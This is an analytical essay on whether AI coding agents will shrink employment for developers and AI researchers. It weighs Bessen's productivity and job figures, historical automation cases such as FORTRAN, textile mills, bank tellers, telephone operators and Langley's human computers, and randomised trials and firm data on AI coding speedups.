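If productivity grows by 3.9 percent a year for 19 years and then by 6.0 percent a year for three, it reaches about 2.46 times its starting level. That matches the 150 percent rise and averages a little over 4 percent a year. Bessen doesn't state which years the 9.3 percent annual growth in output covers. If it covers 2003 to 2025, output grew to 7.1 times its old level. Jobs equal output divided by output per worker, so dividing 7.1 by 2.5 gives 2.8 times as many developers, or growth of 4.8 percent a year.

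Output growth of 9.3 percent a year fits the period since ChatGPT much less well. With productivity growing by 6.0 percent a year, jobs would grow by only about 3 percent a year, adding some 220,000 developers by February 2026. Adding 400,000 would have required output to grow by nearly 12 percent a year. The 9.3 percent is therefore most likely an average since 2003, and demand for software seems to have grown faster than that since ChatGPT, unless the job count and the output figures don't match.

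Smith predicted the growth in developer jobs in early 2023, but a broader count is less encouraging. Crane and Soto tracked all coding-intensive occupations, including programmers, web developers and database administrators as well as software developers. Employment in these occupations grew by about 4.8 percent a year before ChatGPT and about 1 percent a year afterwards. Some of the slowdown came from weak growth in the industries that employ coders, but most of it remained after Crane and Soto adjusted for this. Bessen's figures are compatible with theirs if other coding jobs shrank while developer jobs grew, or if employers gave more of their coders the title of developer.

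Growth since 2003 is also smaller when programmers are counted along with developers. Bessen's growth rates imply about 880,000 developers in 2003. Adding the full-time programmers of each period gives about 1.4 million people in 2003 and 2.9 million now, so the combined workforce roughly doubled, while the number of developers alone almost tripled.

The productivity figures also suggest that AI's gains in coding have been slow to show up in the industry's output. Bessen cites case studies in which AI raised developers' output by 30 percent, 50 percent or more. If those studies are right, most of the gain had not yet appeared by 2025, when output per developer was only about 6 percent above the earlier trend. Many developers may not have been using AI much yet, and Bessen calls the recent data "only suggestive".

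### Whether the tools created the jobs

Bessen finds it hard to see why "a mere 50 percent improvement" in productivity wouldn't add jobs when a much larger earlier improvement did. This argument assumes that cheaper software caused the growth in demand, but demand may have grown for other reasons.

The most important of these is probably the price of computers. Programs need machines to run on, so people buy more software when machines get cheaper, even if programmers work as before. Backus noticed the falling price of hardware in the 1950s, Critchlow and colleagues in the 1970s and Martin in the 1980s. The share of American households with a computer rose from 8 percent in 1984 to 85 percent in 2014, and programmers' tools can't explain most of that rise.

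In the FORTRAN example, a scientific problem cost $300 to solve, including $100 that was mostly for the machine. FORTRAN alone cut the total to $140. A machine ten times cheaper would have cut it to $210 without FORTRAN, and the two together cut it to $50. A customer who had ten times as many problems solved at $50 as at $300 was responding to both FORTRAN and the cheaper machine.

Cheap hardware also made the tools practical. Before FORTRAN, most systems that simplified programming slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten, which few users could afford while machine time was expensive. As machine time got cheaper, programmers could accept slower programs to make coding easier. Some of the productivity that Bessen attributes to tools may therefore also come from hardware.

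This greatly affects the conclusion about jobs. The table below uses Bessen's figures for 2003 to 2025, a 7.1-fold rise in output and a 2.5-fold rise in productivity, and assumes that the price of software fell in proportion to the rise in productivity. Each row assumes a different rate of demand growth from causes other than cheaper software, such as smartphones or general economic growth.

| Yearly growth in demand from other causes | Demand elasticity needed to explain the rest | Developers in 2025 without better tools |
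|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1 | same as in 2003 |
| 3% | 1.4 | 1.9 times as many |
| 6% | 0.7 | 3.6 times as many |

In every row, the actual number of developers grew by a factor of 2.8. If nothing else raised demand, better tools created all of the new jobs. If other causes raised demand by 6 percent a year, there would have been more developers without the tools, so the tools reduced the number of jobs even though the total rose. The tools added jobs only if other causes raised demand by less than 4.8 percent a year, the rate at which the number of developers grew.

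The employment figures don't show which row is correct. A rate near the dividing line seems quite possible, because over those two decades people bought smartphones and companies moved much of their business onto the internet. Since 2022, companies have also needed developers to build AI products, which raises demand for developers whether or not AI helps them code faster.

Software prices are also hard to measure. To calculate real output, statisticians divide sales by a price index, but a new version of a program is rarely the same product as the old one, and a company that orders a custom program usually buys it only once. Much open-source software has no price at all. An error in the index affects measured output and productivity equally, so it doesn't change the number of jobs, but it does change the apparent elasticity. If the index exaggerated the yearly fall in prices by 2 percentage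 points, the elasticity in the top row would be about 3.2 instead of 2.1. A similar error that began in 2022 would be enough to explain the whole acceleration from 3.9 to 6.0 percent.

These objections show that the number of programmers can grow while their tools improve, which rules out the simplest prediction of mass unemployment. They don't show that better tools destroyed jobs, or what would have happened without those tools.

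### From programmers to AI researchers

AI researchers could follow the same path only if some work remained that people do better or more cheaply than agents. With every tool from FORTRAN to cloud services, a person still had to decide what the program should do and work out why it had failed. In the 1957 example, the compiler wrote the machine instructions, but the programmer found the error by studying the output. A coding agent can now write the code and find the error. Bessen accepts that software employment could fall if nobody had to work on the software, but expects that people will still be needed in the near future to design products and verify that they work. In AI research, the equivalent is research judgement, and the history of compilers does little to help predict how long agents will lack it.

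Demand would also have to grow as fast as the agents raise productivity. At the average rate since 2003, a 50 percent rise in productivity takes about ten years. If the agents brought that rise in two years and output kept growing by 9.3 percent a year, output would rise by 19 percent and the number of jobs would fall by 20 percent. The agents might make demand grow faster, as earlier tools may have done, but companies need time to think of new products and find customers for them.

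FORTRAN is the best historical evidence that a workforce can absorb a sudden jump in productivity. It made coding several times faster and spread to most of its potential users within about two years, and the number of computer jobs more than quadrupled over the following decade. But in 1957 most organisations had not yet bought a computer. By 2003, software was already a large industry, and its output grew more slowly. AI research is also young and growing fast, so it may be closer to programming in 1957 than in 2003. If so, several years of strong hiring would be weak evidence of what happens once the field matures.

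The biggest difference between programming and AI research could be the price of computing power. Programmers benefited from machines that kept getting cheaper, while AI researchers compete for scarce chips. If the FORTRAN example were reversed, a $300 project would spend $200 on compute for experiments and $100 on people's work. Making that work five times cheaper would cut the project's cost only to $220, and each project would still need the same chips. Unless the laboratory could get more chips, or get more out of each one, it could run few of the extra projects its researchers now had time for.

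## Other jobs that were partly or fully automated

From 1820 to 1995, output per hour of work in American cotton mills grew by about 3 percent a year. The mills added workers for more than a century, then cut most of their jobs. The pace of automation hardly changed over that time, so it can't explain the reversal.

### Cotton, steel and cars

Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, attributes the turn to demand. According to Bessen's shorter article *Automation and jobs*, the average adult in the early nineteenth century had only one set of clothing, because cloth was expensive and families made much of it at home. As power looms lowered the price, people bought more clothes, and later curtains and upholstery. Output per hour rose almost 30-fold during the nineteenth century, but Americans bought 100 times as much cotton cloth, so making it took more than three times as much labour. By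 the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full closets, and lower prices no longer increased sales much.

Economists call this satiation, meaning that demand becomes satisfied. Bessen estimates how far demand elasticity fell in three industries. Better machines add jobs only while that elasticity is above 1.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
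| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars and trucks | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Between 1950 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from 350,000 to 16,000 in cotton and synthetic textiles, and from 550,000 to 100,000 in steel. Bessen attributes 71 percent of the textile losses and 80 percent of the steel losses to productivity growing faster than demand. Trade mattered more towards the end of this period. Productivity explains only about a third of the textile jobs lost after 1995, when foreign competition was putting the American clothing makers who bought the cloth out of business.

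The elasticities are rough, as Bessen says. They come from a curve that relates consumption per person to productivity alone, so some of the sales attributed to cheaper cloth may have had other causes. Bessen could also draw the whole curve only in hindsight. A mill owner in 1850 had seen sales and employment grow for decades, and could not have told from those figures when demand would level off.

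### Bank tellers and accounting clerks

Cash machines took over part of a bank teller's job, but a June 1982 article in the US government's *Monthly Labor Review*, cited by Bankrate, found that they had lengthened banking hours without eliminating teller jobs. Banks were opening branches in the growing suburbs, and those branches needed staff. The number of branches kept rising until 2010, when it peaked at more than 90,000, according to the Richmond Fed (2025).

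Banks may have opened more branches partly because each one needed fewer tellers and so cost less to run, which is a common explanation. But new suburbs would have attracted branches anyway.

The decline came with a different technology, online and phone banking, which left many customers with no reason to visit a branch. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the loss of both branches and tellers to this shift. Banks have closed roughly 20,000 branches since the peak. The bureau counted 520,500 tellers in 2014 and expected about 480,000 in 2024, as CUInsight, a news site for credit unions, reported at the time. By 2025 there were 339,200, a fall more than four times as large as the bureau had expected. Banks seem to have shrunk the job largely by hiring less. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the drop in employment since 2010 at nearly 30 percent and the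 drop in job postings at almost two-thirds.

An agent that writes a researcher's code is like the cash machine, because the researcher still has to run the project. An agent that could take a question and return a reliable answer would be more like the banking app.

Accounting clerks had no such period of growth. Spreadsheets, on sale from 1979, and other accounting software took over much of their routine work, and by Autor and Thompson's figures there were about half a million fewer clerks in 2018 than in 1980. The number of accountants grew over the same decades. Spreadsheets made it easy to try out a different budget or tax plan, and clients still wanted an accountant to tell them which one to choose. More complicated tax and financial rules also made work for accountants, so software was not the only cause of the growth. Few clerks could have become accountants without years of further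 training.

### Telephone operators

In early telephone exchanges, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a board. The first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, but the Bell System, the group of AT&T companies that dominated American telephony, didn't open a fully automatic office until 1921. *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019) explains that Bell's managers valued operators' other services, which included taking messages, giving the time and calling the police. The managers changed their minds when wages rose steeply after the First World War.

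*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched to dial telephones at different times to measure the effect on operators. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. When a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent.

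Yet the national number of operators rose. The telephone industry had about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, when almost a third of Bell's telephones had dials. Hotels, hospitals and large firms also hired operators for their own switchboards, about 41,000 of them by 1940. Price's counts are higher, rising from 178,000 in 1920 to 342,000 around the middle of the century. People were making more calls, most exchanges were still manual at first, and even the automatic ones needed operators for long-distance calls and emergencies. Automatic switching eliminated most of the operator jobs held by young women wherever a company installed it, but for some thirty years these losses could not be seen in the national totals.

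By 1960 there were fewer than 250,000 operators. In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker suggested that the decline might be nearly over, because no machine in the foreseeable future would handle every kind of call that operators still dealt with, such as conference calls and credit card calls. Bell installed its first permanent electronic exchange the following year. Baker was right about what machines couldn't do in 1964, but by 1984 they could do more. Price puts the number of operators at 40,000 in 1984, and at 1,460 in the telecommunications industry in 2019.

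Feigenbaum and Gross also traced what became of the operators. Most women changed their names when they married, so to follow them between censuses Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that descendants had posted on a genealogy website. They matched about 27,000 operators and compared them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Automation made operators about 8 percentage points, or roughly a third, less likely to still be operators ten years later. Operators over 25 were also about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all, and those who did work were more often in lower-paid occupations.

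Young women who started looking for work after the change did much better. They were as likely to have a job as earlier generations, because offices hired more typists and secretaries and restaurants hired more staff. These new jobs were mostly outside the telephone industry and did little to help women who had spent their working lives as operators.

### Human computers

The closest parallel to coding in AI research is probably calculation in aeronautics. Before electronic computers, a "computer" was a person who did calculations by hand. In 1935 the Langley laboratory, the main research centre of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA, later part of NASA), set up a pool of five women to do calculations that its engineers had been doing themselves. Langley had 75 computers in 1942 and had trained about 400 by 1946, according to *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and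 Gainer, 2012).

The human computers' work came in the middle of each experiment, much as coding does in an AI laboratory. Engineers designed a test and ran it in a wind tunnel, where a camera recorded columns of liquid that rose and fell with the air pressure. The computers read the measurements off the film, ran the calculations with slide rules and mechanical calculators, and plotted the results. The engineers used the plots to design the next test.

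Langley's engineers handed over their arithmetic twice, first to human computers and later to machines. A 1942 document praised the human computers for doing more in a morning than an engineer could finish in a day. A junior computer earned $1,440 a year and a junior engineer $2,600, so if the praise was accurate, a calculation cost little more than a quarter of what it had before. The engineers turned to other parts of their research. Langley's staff grew from 940 in 1941 to 3,220 in 1945, but growth was unsurprising during the Second World War.

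NACA acquired its first electronic computer in 1947, and machines eventually took over all the arithmetic that human computers had done. The human computers at Langley had also developed calculation methods for aeronautics, edited handbooks and co-written research reports with engineers. Some of that work continued under other job titles.

The occupation took decades to disappear. Langley was still hiring human computers in 1967, twenty years after the first machine. Smithsonian magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026) dates the end to the 1980s, when there were enough electronic computers to meet the demand. Scientists wanted so many calculations done that for a long time there was work for both people and machines.

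Some of the women became programmers. A group under Sara Bullock programmed the 1947 machine. Holland recounts on the History Channel's website that most male engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California distrusted the new machines and dismissed programming as "women's work", so the first programmers there were women. Scientific American's *The Story of NASA’s Real “Hidden Figures”* describes how members of Langley's segregated group of black computers became engineers, programmers and managers.

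We don't know how many human computers made the move. The Human Computer Project, which collects the histories of the hundreds of women who did this work for NACA and NASA, is still recovering their names. The best-known stories are about women with remarkable careers, so they are much less likely to include a computer who left when her section closed. The telephone study followed ordinary operators into worse jobs or out of work, but there seems to be no similar study of human computers.

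Even the women who succeeded often struggled to advance. Christine Darden had studied programming in college before Langley hired her as a computer in 1967. After five years of computing and programming without a promotion, she transferred to research on sonic booms, earned a doctorate and became an engineer. Programming had absorbed some of the displaced women, but it later grew mainly by hiring men. Women's participation in computing jobs peaked in the late 1980s and then declined for twenty years, according to Smithsonian magazine.

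The number of scientists and engineers in the United States grew as electronic computers spread, but it is much harder to show that computers caused the growth. Langley had more than tripled its staff before it had access to one, and the Cold War and the space race later brought far more research funding. Computers probably helped by making it worthwhile to study problems that nobody would have attempted by hand, but no one can observe how Langley would have grown without them.

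McLennan and Gainer credit the human computers with helping the laboratory keep pace with the war and the early space race, but don't estimate how much they sped up research. Faster arithmetic shortened the wait between tests, but people still had to build the next model, book the wind tunnel and decide what to try.

At an AI company, a person who only writes code to someone else's specification is like a human computer at Langley. A researcher who codes their own experiments is more like a Langley engineer in 1934, about to hand over the arithmetic. Most technical staff at a company like Anthropic do both research and engineering, so more of them probably resemble the engineers, which is encouraging for their jobs.

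The machines are less comparable. An electronic computer needed a person to write its instructions, so it created programming jobs while it destroyed computing jobs. A coding agent writes the instructions itself, and agents can also do part of the new work of directing and checking other agents. Coding agents might also go on to design AI experiments, whereas no machine at Langley in 1950 was going to design wind-tunnel tests.

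### How AI research compares

| Job | What machines took over | Did demand have room to grow? | How long the number of jobs grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton mill worker | Much of the work | Yes, until the mid-twentieth century | Over a century |
| Bank teller | Cash handling, then most branch visits | Yes, while banks added branches | Until about 2010 |
| Accounting clerk | The routine part | Not enough to save the jobs | Fewer in 2018 than in 1980 |
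| Telephone operator | Connecting calls, then almost everything | Yes | About 30 years after Bell's first dial office |
| Human computer | All the arithmetic | Yes | Unclear |

Jobs grew for a long time where people still did an essential part of the work and customers wanted much more of the product. One condition alone was not enough. Textile mills still needed workers in 1960, but customers already had enough cloth. Hardly any telephone calls needed an operator by 1984, even though Americans were making more calls than ever.

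AI research currently appears to meet both conditions. People still choose the questions and judge the results, and AI companies have more ideas than they can pursue. As long as the companies can get enough chips, the demand looks more secure than the need for people, because AI developers are trying to automate research judgement as well.

Even if employment in AI research follows the same pattern as in cotton, it may change much faster. Cotton mills took a century to raise output per hour 30-fold. A laboratory that doubled its productivity every year would achieve the same increase in about five years. Bessen points out that job growth ends sooner when automation is faster. People would also have less time to change occupations, and many telephone operators ended up worse off even with decades of warning.

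Bessen's evidence that complete automation is rare is that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation by 2010. But an occupation that has lost nearly all its workers, like telephone operator, still counts as surviving. No machine in those sixty years could learn one task after another within the same job, either. In 2019 Bessen limited the forecast of continued job growth to the next ten or twenty years, partly because AI might later replace people completely in many more occupations.

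Economists and historians retell these cases because each makes a point well, so they are not a representative sample of automated jobs. The number that ended in job growth is therefore weak evidence about the odds for AI researchers. In several cases, demand was also rising for reasons other than automation, such as new suburbs or a world war.

They are even weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement, because cheaper cloth did not help anyone build better looms. Electronic computers are a partial exception, because engineers soon used them to design better computers. Progress was fast for decades, but the industry needed more and more engineers to sustain it.

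## Experiments on how much AI speeds up coding

Employment records mix the effect of a tool with everything else that happened at the same time, such as falling computer prices or a war. Researchers can isolate the tool's effect by randomly choosing who gets it. In a large enough group, people with and without the tool will be about equally skilled and have about equally hard work, so a clear difference in their speed comes from the tool.

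### GitHub Copilot

The first widely cited experiment of this kind tested GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next few lines of code as a programmer typed. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as they could. Those with Copilot took 55.8 percent less time than those without it, which made them a little over twice as fast. *Dear Diary* (2024), which describes a later workplace trial, reports that the earlier experiment took place in spring 2022 with 95 professional programmers. It adds that the share who finished did not differ significantly between the groups.

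*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, calls this the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers. The figure comes from one exercise of about two hours, and three of the study's four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller gain at Google, where developers with AI were about 21 percent faster.

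Cui, Demirer and colleagues, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed trials that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran on 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs. For seven months at Microsoft and four at Accenture, some developers had Copilot and others didn't. The manufacturer gave it to everyone within two months, but some teams got it up to six weeks before others. Across the three companies, developers using Copilot completed 26 percent more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 6 to 46 percent.

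Walsh reports in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers* that recent hires and junior developers gained 27 to 39 percent, while senior developers gained 8 to 13 percent. The lower range is probably the better guide to an AI company full of experienced engineers. Cui and colleagues did not see the code, so they couldn't tell whether its quality had changed.

### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, designed a trial to avoid two weaknesses of earlier ones. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) points out that a basic web server, as a test task, is unlike most software work and probably resembles many programs in the AI's training data. Counting completed tasks can also mislead, because people with AI may split the same work into more pieces.

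The experiment included 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were large, averaging about 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

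The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. The raw difference in average times was 34 percent, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19 percent figure adjusts for that.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Outside experts were no more accurate, with economists predicting a cut of 39 percent and machine learning researchers 38 percent.

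Becker and colleagues also found that developers with AI wrote 47 percent more lines of code per hour they had expected the task to take. Measuring productivity by lines of code would therefore have shown a large gain, even though the tools made developers slower. Developers may have spent some of the extra time doing more than the task required, but those who reported doing so were slowed down less than the others.

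Screen recordings show where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- developers were too optimistic about what AI could do
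- they already knew their projects very well
- the projects were large and complex
- the AI was unreliable
- it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked

The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew better, and Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speedups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. AI research involves both kinds of work, from the program for a single experiment, which may be short and new, to the large system that trains a company's main model, which its engineers know well.

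The contrast with the Copilot experiment fits a wider pattern. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity published up to 2025. It expressed gains in standard deviations to compare studies that measured productivity differently. The average gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

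One trial with 16 people also can't show how AI affects programmers in general. A LessWrong post, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates what similar trials might find if their results varied as much as those of trials in economics. On that assumption, AI's average effect could range from cutting the time tasks take by 55 percent to increasing it by 193 percent, with about a 72 percent chance of a slowdown.

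### METR's follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. In the table, a minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
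| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR writes "a speedup of -18%" to mean that developers worked faster, though the minus sign suggests a slowdown. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) found posts that wrongly presented the figure as a proven 18 percent productivity boost. Both late-2025 ranges include zero. The original developers' ranges from the two trials also overlap slightly, so even their improvement isn't certain.

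METR called its own data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI, and another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it easier to refuse to take part.

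Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each. All ten would then take 74 hours instead of 100, a saving of 26 percent. If the developer withholds from the trial the two tasks where AI helps most, the remaining eight take 72 hours instead of 80, and the measured saving is only 10 percent.

METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), put the speedup across the whole sample at 6 percent. It then tried to correct for the missing developers and tasks, using values deliberately chosen to favour large gains, and got about 20 percent. The correction is largely guesswork because nobody measured the missing developers and tasks.

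Working time was also hard to record in the trial. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how many hours the agent's task had taken them.

### Why people feel faster than they are

Surveys don't require participants to give up AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and managers, between February and April. The median respondent said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question, and made them three times as fast.

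METR gives several reasons to doubt these answers. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people reported gains of tenfold or more in at least two answers. METR could look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

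Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The developers in METR's first trial believed something similar at that time, estimating that tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI. The tasks actually took 1.19 times as long, so the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overestimated by as much, a reported doubling would be a real gain of about a third. But the respondents were different people using better tools, and nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size.

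It isn't clear why the developers misjudged their speed. Some told Becker and colleagues that working with AI took less effort, which might make an hour feel shorter, but the evidence for this explanation was mixed.

People can also report their speed correctly and still overstate how much more useful work they get done, because AI changes which tasks they choose. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who used to write four documents and four pieces of code in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time for code, and the engineer now writes four documents and eight pieces of code a day. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the engineer seems to be 1.5 times as fast. But the old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, which is only 1.33 times as fast.

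The gain in value lies between the two. If documents and code are worth more in balance, so that value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pieces of code, value rises by a factor of 1.41. The three measures differ more when AI speeds up coding more. For example, if AI makes code five times as fast to write, the engineer's speed rises by a factor of 1.67 on the old mix of tasks and 3 on the new mix, while value rises by a factor of 2.24. A company that relied on the figure of 3 would expect to need a third of its staff to produce the same value, but it would need about 45 percent.

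METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it easy "Cadillac tasks", such as building a polished display when a rough chart would have been enough. In another study, METR (2026) had an AI model read 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimates implied that the staff worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. But when one of them checked a sample of their own work, tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done made up about 47 percent of the estimated time. METR treats the speedup figures as a rough upper limit on the real gain.

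The person with the highest figure in that study ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly used one at a time. METR gave developers one task at a time in its trials, so the trials may have missed some of the benefit of agents. However, the extra tasks done in parallel may be less valuable.

### Trials of coding agents in 2026

In a small trial of work close to AI research, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026, *Life After Benchmark Saturation*) had five people try to reproduce results from 20 machine learning and social science papers. The researchers randomly assigned each person to work on a given paper either by hand or with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4. Sessions by hand lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with Codex. The real difference was probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions by hand reached the three-hour limit and none of the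 Codex sessions did.

Codex completed 19 of its 25 sessions without help after a person started it. The sessions were about half as long, but the human labour may have fallen by much more, since the person could have done something else while the agent worked. A company deciding how many people it needs would care more about that labour than about session length.

The five participants also wrote the paper, and they had no independent way to check whether the reproductions were correct. Each session began with a published result to reproduce, so the trial left out most of the research judgement in a real project. The participants mainly set up, ran and repaired code.

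*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, October 2026) reported much weaker results from four programmers of industrial robots. On two days eight weeks apart, each programmer did half of the tasks with an agent and half without. The agent didn't make them faster or improve their work, except on one task that required very repetitive code. Their firm couldn't send its customers' data to an outside service, so the agent used GPT-OSS 120B, running on the firm's own server. Results with the agent improved on the second day, after the programmers had practised and Fares and Herbold had changed its setup. A one-day trial could therefore miss much of what people gain once they know how to use an agent.

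A gain on one task can also create work later. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a simple game as a web page. Half used an agent, running on the older model GPT-4.1, that edited their code, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The students with the agent finished sooner and made fewer mistakes, but they understood their own code less well. When all the students then had to extend their game without the agent, those who had used it did little better than the rest. This could matter in research when a model's score rises by two points and someone has to work out whether a good idea or a bug caused it.

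### From a faster task to a number of jobs

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that studies with assigned tasks can't show whether developers get more done in their actual work. Even Peng and colleagues' large gain is smaller across a whole job when coding is only part of it. If coding takes 40 percent of a research team's time, AI cuts that time by 55.8 percent, and nothing else changes, the team needs 22 percent less labour for each project. A laboratory with 100 people could do the same research with 78, or about 29 percent more research with all 100.

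A randomised trial can't show which of these a laboratory would choose. At Microsoft, the developers with and without Copilot worked for the same employer, so any effect on its hiring would have affected both groups. Walsh cites the three-company study as an example of employees taking on more projects rather than companies cutting staff, but a trial that compares colleagues over a few months could hardly have revealed staff cuts. Company and payroll records can show changes in hiring, but AI use in those records isn't randomly assigned.

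The trials also can't show how much faster AI itself will improve. METR says it doesn't know how to estimate the pace of AI progress from the gains of individual workers. Even if researchers prepare more experiments, a shortage of chips may delay running them.

Better AI tools make these trials harder to run. At METR's later rate of $50 an hour, a task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI costs $1,000 without AI and $100 with it. The developer working without AI also has to spend 18 more hours on it. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a restricted chatbot partly because it is hard to keep students from using any AI, so their trial doesn't measure the full difference between an agent and no AI.

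METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same task. Using the same task would bring back the problem with the web server. METR could also have each developer work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. An AI company that ran such a trial on its own research would have to have some staff work without agents for weeks while its competitors kept using theirs.

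## Company and payroll records since 2022

Companies choose when to buy AI tools, and early buyers differ from the rest. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,414 large companies in the Americas and Europe. The companies that later bought GitHub Copilot had been hiring faster than the others before it went on sale to businesses.

Simply comparing companies that bought Copilot with those that didn't gives conflicting results. Compared with non-buyers, buyers' technical hiring fell by 10 percent after November 2022, but their technical workforce was 6.7 percent larger. Both results mostly reflect a 2021 hiring boom that was bigger at the companies that later bought Copilot. To measure the effect of AI, researchers need to compare companies that differ in little except when they got it.

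### Coding agents at 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses a staggered difference-in-differences design to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Suppose one firm gives its engineers coding agents in March and a similar firm does so in September. Between February and June, the amount of code rises by 40 percent at the first firm and 10 percent at the second. The second firm had no agents yet, so its 10 percent must have other causes, and the estimated effect of the agents is the remaining 30 percentage points.

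The method works only if both firms would have grown at the same pace without agents. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because legal checks, security approval and small trials delay adoption by very different amounts, for reasons that have little to do with growth. But a firm with a lot of software to build might also speed up the checks, and the method would then attribute to agents work that the firm was about to do anyway.

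The data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineers are working on. The data cover about 300 million work events, such as a saved change to a program or a calendar meeting, between January 2021 and March 2026. In the table, "assistants" are tools that suggest code as a person works.

| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
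| Lines of code | +12% (could be chance) | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (batches of code sent for review) | +5% (could be chance) | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small rise (could be chance) | Small rise (could be chance), at most 12% |

Employment didn't measurably change either. Chen and Stratton used LinkedIn profiles to count all staff and Jellyfish activity to count engineers. For agents, they ruled out falls of more than 2.9 percent in total staff and 13.8 percent in engineers.

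The limit for engineers is loose, since a firm that went from 100 engineers to 87 would still be within it. The limit for total staff is much tighter, but it is little help in judging changes in the number of engineers, because in a firm of 800 people with 100 engineers, losing 23 engineers would reduce total staff by only 2.9 percent. The study is good evidence against mass layoffs of engineers, but it could easily miss a year or two of weak hiring.

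### The code-review bottleneck

At most software companies, a colleague has to approve a pull request before it becomes part of the product. Chen and Stratton found that this step got slower after coding agents came into use. The average time between submitting and merging a pull request rose by 49 percent, according to Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which quotes an Ars Technica report. Reviewers left 35 percent more comments per pull request and asked for changes nearly twice as often. The share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14 percent.

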